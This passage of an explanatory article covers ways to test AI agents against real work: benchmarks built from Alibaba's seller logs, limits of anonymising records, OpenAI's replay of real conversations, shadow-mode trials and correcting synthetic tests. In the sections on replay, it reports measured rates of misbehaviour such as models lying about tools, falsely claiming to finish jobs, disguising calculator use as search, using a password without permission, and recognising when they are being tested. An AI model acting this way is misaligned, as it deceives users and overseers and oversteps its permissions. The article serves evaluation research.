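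Privacy advocates have warned that the archives can expose identifiable workers, and have asked the Federal Trade Commission for more oversight. SimpleClosure removes personal information before a sale, according to beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*, which quotes the Forbes article.

### From 1.6 million conversations to 107 tasks

A company that runs an agent can make test tasks from its own records of use. Alibaba.com, an online marketplace for trade between businesses, did this with conversations from its agent for online sellers. The Chinese technology writer 数字生命卡兹克, in *说一个反常识的真相，Agent如今在真实工作场景的成功率依然很低*, describes how the team arrived at the 107 tasks of RealReplicaBench:

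| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Complete conversations | About 1.6 million | |
| Workflows | About 200,000 | 1 in 8 |
| Workflows of high commercial value | About 2,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Tasks that are reproducible and have a clear result | 107 | 1 in 19 |

The first step probably removes quick questions and abandoned requests, and merges conversations about the same kind of job. The second removes small routine jobs, which are each worth little but may fill much of a seller's day. The last step probably does the most to make the tasks less like ordinary work. A task isn't reproducible if it depends on that morning's freight prices or on how a supplier happened to reply. A task has no clear result if two experienced buyers would reasonably choose different suppliers. Builders of fictional companies leave out the same kinds of work for the same reason, so starting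 from real conversations does not solve the problem.

The selection also loses information about how common each kind of work is. This affects which agent looks best, because no model led in every category. On CommerceAgentBench, which appears to be the same test under another name, one model was best at requests for quotes, another at settling claims, and a third at handling returns, according to *AI agents can talk, but can they actually do the work?* by Alibaba.com president Kuo Zhang (2026).

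Suppose agent A passes 70% of quote tasks and 40% of claims tasks, while agent B passes 55% and 60%. On a test with equal numbers of each, B scores higher, 57.5% to 55%. At a firm where quotes make up 80% of the work and claims the rest, A would score higher, 64% to 56%. A firm that knows its own mix of work can reweight the results to match, but only if the benchmark publishes them by category and has enough tasks in each.

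Claude Opus 5 came first in the results 数字生命卡兹克 reports, passing 65 of the 107 tasks (60.75%). Kuo Zhang gives 61.7% for the best model, which would be 66 tasks. Only two models passed more than half the tasks with a general-purpose agent program, but six did with Alibaba's own. The tasks may suit that program because they come from its users, or the program may be better at commerce.

The tasks also run in partly invented environments. In one, the agent has to plan a shipment from Dongguan to Dallas and book the sea leg on a simulated freight platform. Testing with real shipping companies would leave them with bookings nobody intended to use.

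### What disappears along with the names

Another of Alibaba's tasks shows why companies can't just remove identifying details from their records and share the rest. Dana, a purchasing manager, returns from a few days away to about 300 emails. The agent must find the cheapest qualified source of aluminum laptop stands among 20 suppliers. Some suppliers have sent quotes under several contact names, email addresses and domains, and four groups of suppliers have similar names but are different companies. The agent has to compare factory addresses, phone numbers, export licenses and the names on bank accounts to work out which quotes come from the same supplier. It must also flag three suspicious emails that ask for payment to a new account.

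If software replaced every bank account number with the words "bank account", the agent could no longer match two quotes from the same supplier or tell fraudulent requests from the others. Nobody could complete the task, but the agent would still be marked wrong when its answer was compared with the stored one.

A better method replaces each value with the same substitute wherever it appears, so that one account always becomes "account 17". This preserves exact matches but loses partial ones. If a fraudster writes from "bright-metal.com" and the real supplier uses "brightmetal.com", the two domains might become "company 8" and "company 31", which no longer look suspiciously similar. The method would also remove a phone number's country code and the distance between two addresses.

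Software can invent substitutes that keep these resemblances, but the ones that matter have to be worked out first. Preserving more of them also makes the people involved easier to identify. A former employee could probably recognize a supplier from an unusual order, its date and its price, even with every name changed. Some tasks can't be done without information that identifies someone.

### Replaying real conversations

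AI laboratories can avoid sharing records by testing new models on records they already hold. OpenAI researchers described "production evaluations" of this kind in December 2025 and developed the idea further in 2026. Williams and colleagues take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and automatically remove identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the new model's release, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations with it to see how well the tests predicted its behavior.

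They applied the method to four releases, using about 1.3 million conversations. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | Rate for the previous model, GPT-5.2 | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | Actual for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
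| Made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first three rows, replay came closer than a forecast of no change from GPT-5.2 would have. In the last two it did worse, and it wrongly predicted that both kinds of misbehavior would become rarer. ("Calculator hacking" means using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search.)

The typical error was small. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases, so a true rate of 10 might be predicted as 15 or 6.7. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a high correlation is easier to get when some kinds of misbehavior are far more common than others in every model, as they are here. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88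 for replay and 0.87 for assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2.

Replay is more useful when behavior changes. It came closer than the no-change forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but among the 11 kinds whose rate had changed by at least half, it came closer for eight. Williams and colleagues also compared replay with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Over three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by at least half in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts in seven.

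The researchers revised their predictions for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at its actual rates. To find the source of the errors, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which should have reproduced those rates. The replays often didn't, so the largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

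Replay also makes tests much harder for models to recognize. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with about 99% or more of the records from ordinary benchmarks.

These results provide little evidence about office agents. The researchers excluded ChatGPT's business customers, programs that use the model directly, and conversations with attached files, so they left out much of the traffic most like office work. The method also can't measure behavior that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages.

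### Can outsiders use replay?

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested replay with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Predictions from about 100,000 of them were usually within about a factor of three of the actual rates of misbehavior in ChatGPT. But for six kinds of misbehavior connected with agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a job, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. Most WildChat conversations are short exchanges without tools.

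Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare models from different laboratories, and checked the ranking against results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates synthetic conversations to provoke misconduct. The two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs of 11 models. This is some of the better evidence that a synthetic test can rank models in the same order as a test with real conversations. However, newer models generally did better on both, which makes agreement easier, and Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly measure general quality. They also had to infer some of the model names in the Petri results from release dates.

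### When the agent leaves the recorded path

Replay works well for a single reply because everything before it has already happened. But an agent takes many actions, and the record contains only the results of the actions someone took. Suppose the recorded agent looked up an invoice and found it was unpaid, but the new agent emails the customer to ask whether they paid it. The record has no answer from the customer because nobody wrote to them.

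If a new agent had a 90% chance of choosing the recorded action at each step, it would still be on the recorded path after 20 steps in only about 12% of runs (0.9²⁰). A tester could grade only those runs, but the new agent would have behaved like the old one in them, so the tester would miss the differences the test was meant to find.

Letting the agent continue in the live systems would risk real damage, so Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the results of its actions. They tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using a coding agent. The simulating model could consult the original record, a copy of the code from that moment, a collection of past actions and their results, and some live services that it could read but not change.

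To check the simulation, they showed a judging model the real and simulated versions of the same piece of work and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of this material, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. A judge that couldn't tell the two apart would choose the simulated version 50% of the time.

OpenAI later used the method to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 coding tasks. Astra did something seriously objectionable, such as using a password without permission, in 34 tasks, and Sol did so in 73. The simulation was less convincing this time, with the judge choosing it in 42.6% of comparisons. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records, although those came from a mix of other models.

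Offices would be harder to reconstruct than software projects. A test can run a command on a saved copy of the code and record the result, but company records don't show how a colleague would have answered a message that no one sent at the time. When an agent sends such a message, a model has to invent the reply, with all the weaknesses of simulated people. As the agent departs further from the record, more of its surroundings become synthetic.

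### Trials inside the company

A firm can keep both its records and the test private, most simply by building the test from finished work, such as last quarter's support tickets. Outside developers are unlikely to have trained on these tickets, and they reflect the firm's own mix of requests. The firm has to restore its records to how they stood before an employee handled each ticket, or the agent may find the completed refund in the database and copy it. The employee's action isn't always a good answer key, because it may have been wrong or only one of several good options.

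In a silent trial, which software engineers call shadow mode, the agent receives new requests alongside the staff, but nobody acts on its answers. This removes the need to reconstruct old records, but the firm still has to decide who was right when the agent and the staff disagree.

Suppose an agent silently decides 500 refund requests that staff also decide, and agrees with them on 425. Its accuracy may differ from this 85% agreement rate. A manager reviews the 75 disagreements and finds the agent right in 30 and the staff right in 45. The manager also checks 50 of the agreed cases and finds two in which both were wrong, which suggests about 17 shared mistakes among the 425. The agent was therefore right in about 438 cases (88%) and the staff in about 453 (91%).

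A silent trial has the same weakness as replay once the agent needs to act. If the agent asks the customer for a receipt, the customer never sees the request. Silent trials therefore suit work that ends in a single decision better than work that depends on a conversation.

Eventually someone has to let the agent act, usually for a few people at first. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed released agents to their own employees first, because mistakes do less harm there and people can watch more closely. OpenAI also restricted its internal use of Astra at first, then made it more widely available as a coding agent.

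Simulation can reduce the work this process takes by catching obvious faults first. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a company that runs customer-service agents through simulated conversations before testing them on real customers. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the simulation exposed failed tool calls and a faulty server setup. But the company replaced every tool that could change a record with an imitation, so it left problems such as slow systems and unintended changes to be found in the live test.

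A small first stage can miss rare failures, just as a small benchmark can. Its users may also be unusual, like the employees who tried to trick Anthropic's AI shopkeeper.

### Correcting a synthetic test with a small real sample

A firm can run cheap synthetic tests, then use a few expensive real ones to measure the error in the synthetic success rate.

In this made-up example, a firm has a log of 2,000 recent requests. Software generates a synthetic version of each, with invented names and records and a computed answer. The agent passes 75% of them. The firm then picks 200 of the requests at random, has employees work out the correct answers, and tests the agent on copies of the real records. The results for those 200 are:

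| | Passes the real version | Fails the real version |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the synthetic version | 126 | 26 |
| Fails the synthetic version | 2 | 46 |

The agent passes 152 of the synthetic versions (76%) but only 128 of the real ones (64%), so the synthetic test is 12 points too generous. The corrected estimate, which statisticians call a difference estimate, is:

success rate = synthetic rate on all requests + (real rate − synthetic rate) on the sample

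This gives 75% + (64% − 76%) = 63%, with a 95% interval from about 58% to 68%. The synthetic test alone would have given 73% to 77%, which is precise but wrong. The 200 real requests alone would have given 57% to 71%. Adding the synthetic results makes the estimate about as precise as testing 340 real requests would, so employees have about 140 fewer answers to work out.

The saving depends on the same requests being hard for the agent in both their real and synthetic versions. In the example, the two results match for 172 of the 200 requests. If the pass rates stayed at 76% and 64% but the results were unrelated, the margin of error would grow from about 5 points to about 9. The real sample alone has a margin of about 7 points, so the firm would then do better to ignore the synthetic test. The firm can therefore also use the table to check whether its synthetic records help.

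The 12-point correction applies to one agent doing one firm's work. Applying it to a different agent assumes that the synthetic test overstates both agents' performance equally, but the results from public and commercial code suggest that such gaps vary a good deal between models.

Williams and colleagues tried a related kind of calibration. For each type of disallowed content, they fitted a line relating three earlier models' scores on the difficult prompts to their rates of misbehavior in real use, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate from its score. For harassment, the line predicted 47.6 per 100,000 replies, which was closer to the actual rate of 63.4 than replay's prediction of 36.5. But GPT-5.4 had no failures on the prompts about nonviolent wrongdoing, so the line predicted a rate of 0.7, while the actual rate was 11.4.

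A firm that changes agents should therefore run the new one on the 200 real requests as well. This takes little extra work because the employees have already worked out the answers. The requests stay useful only if nobody uses them to tune an agent, and the firm will need new ones when its work changes.
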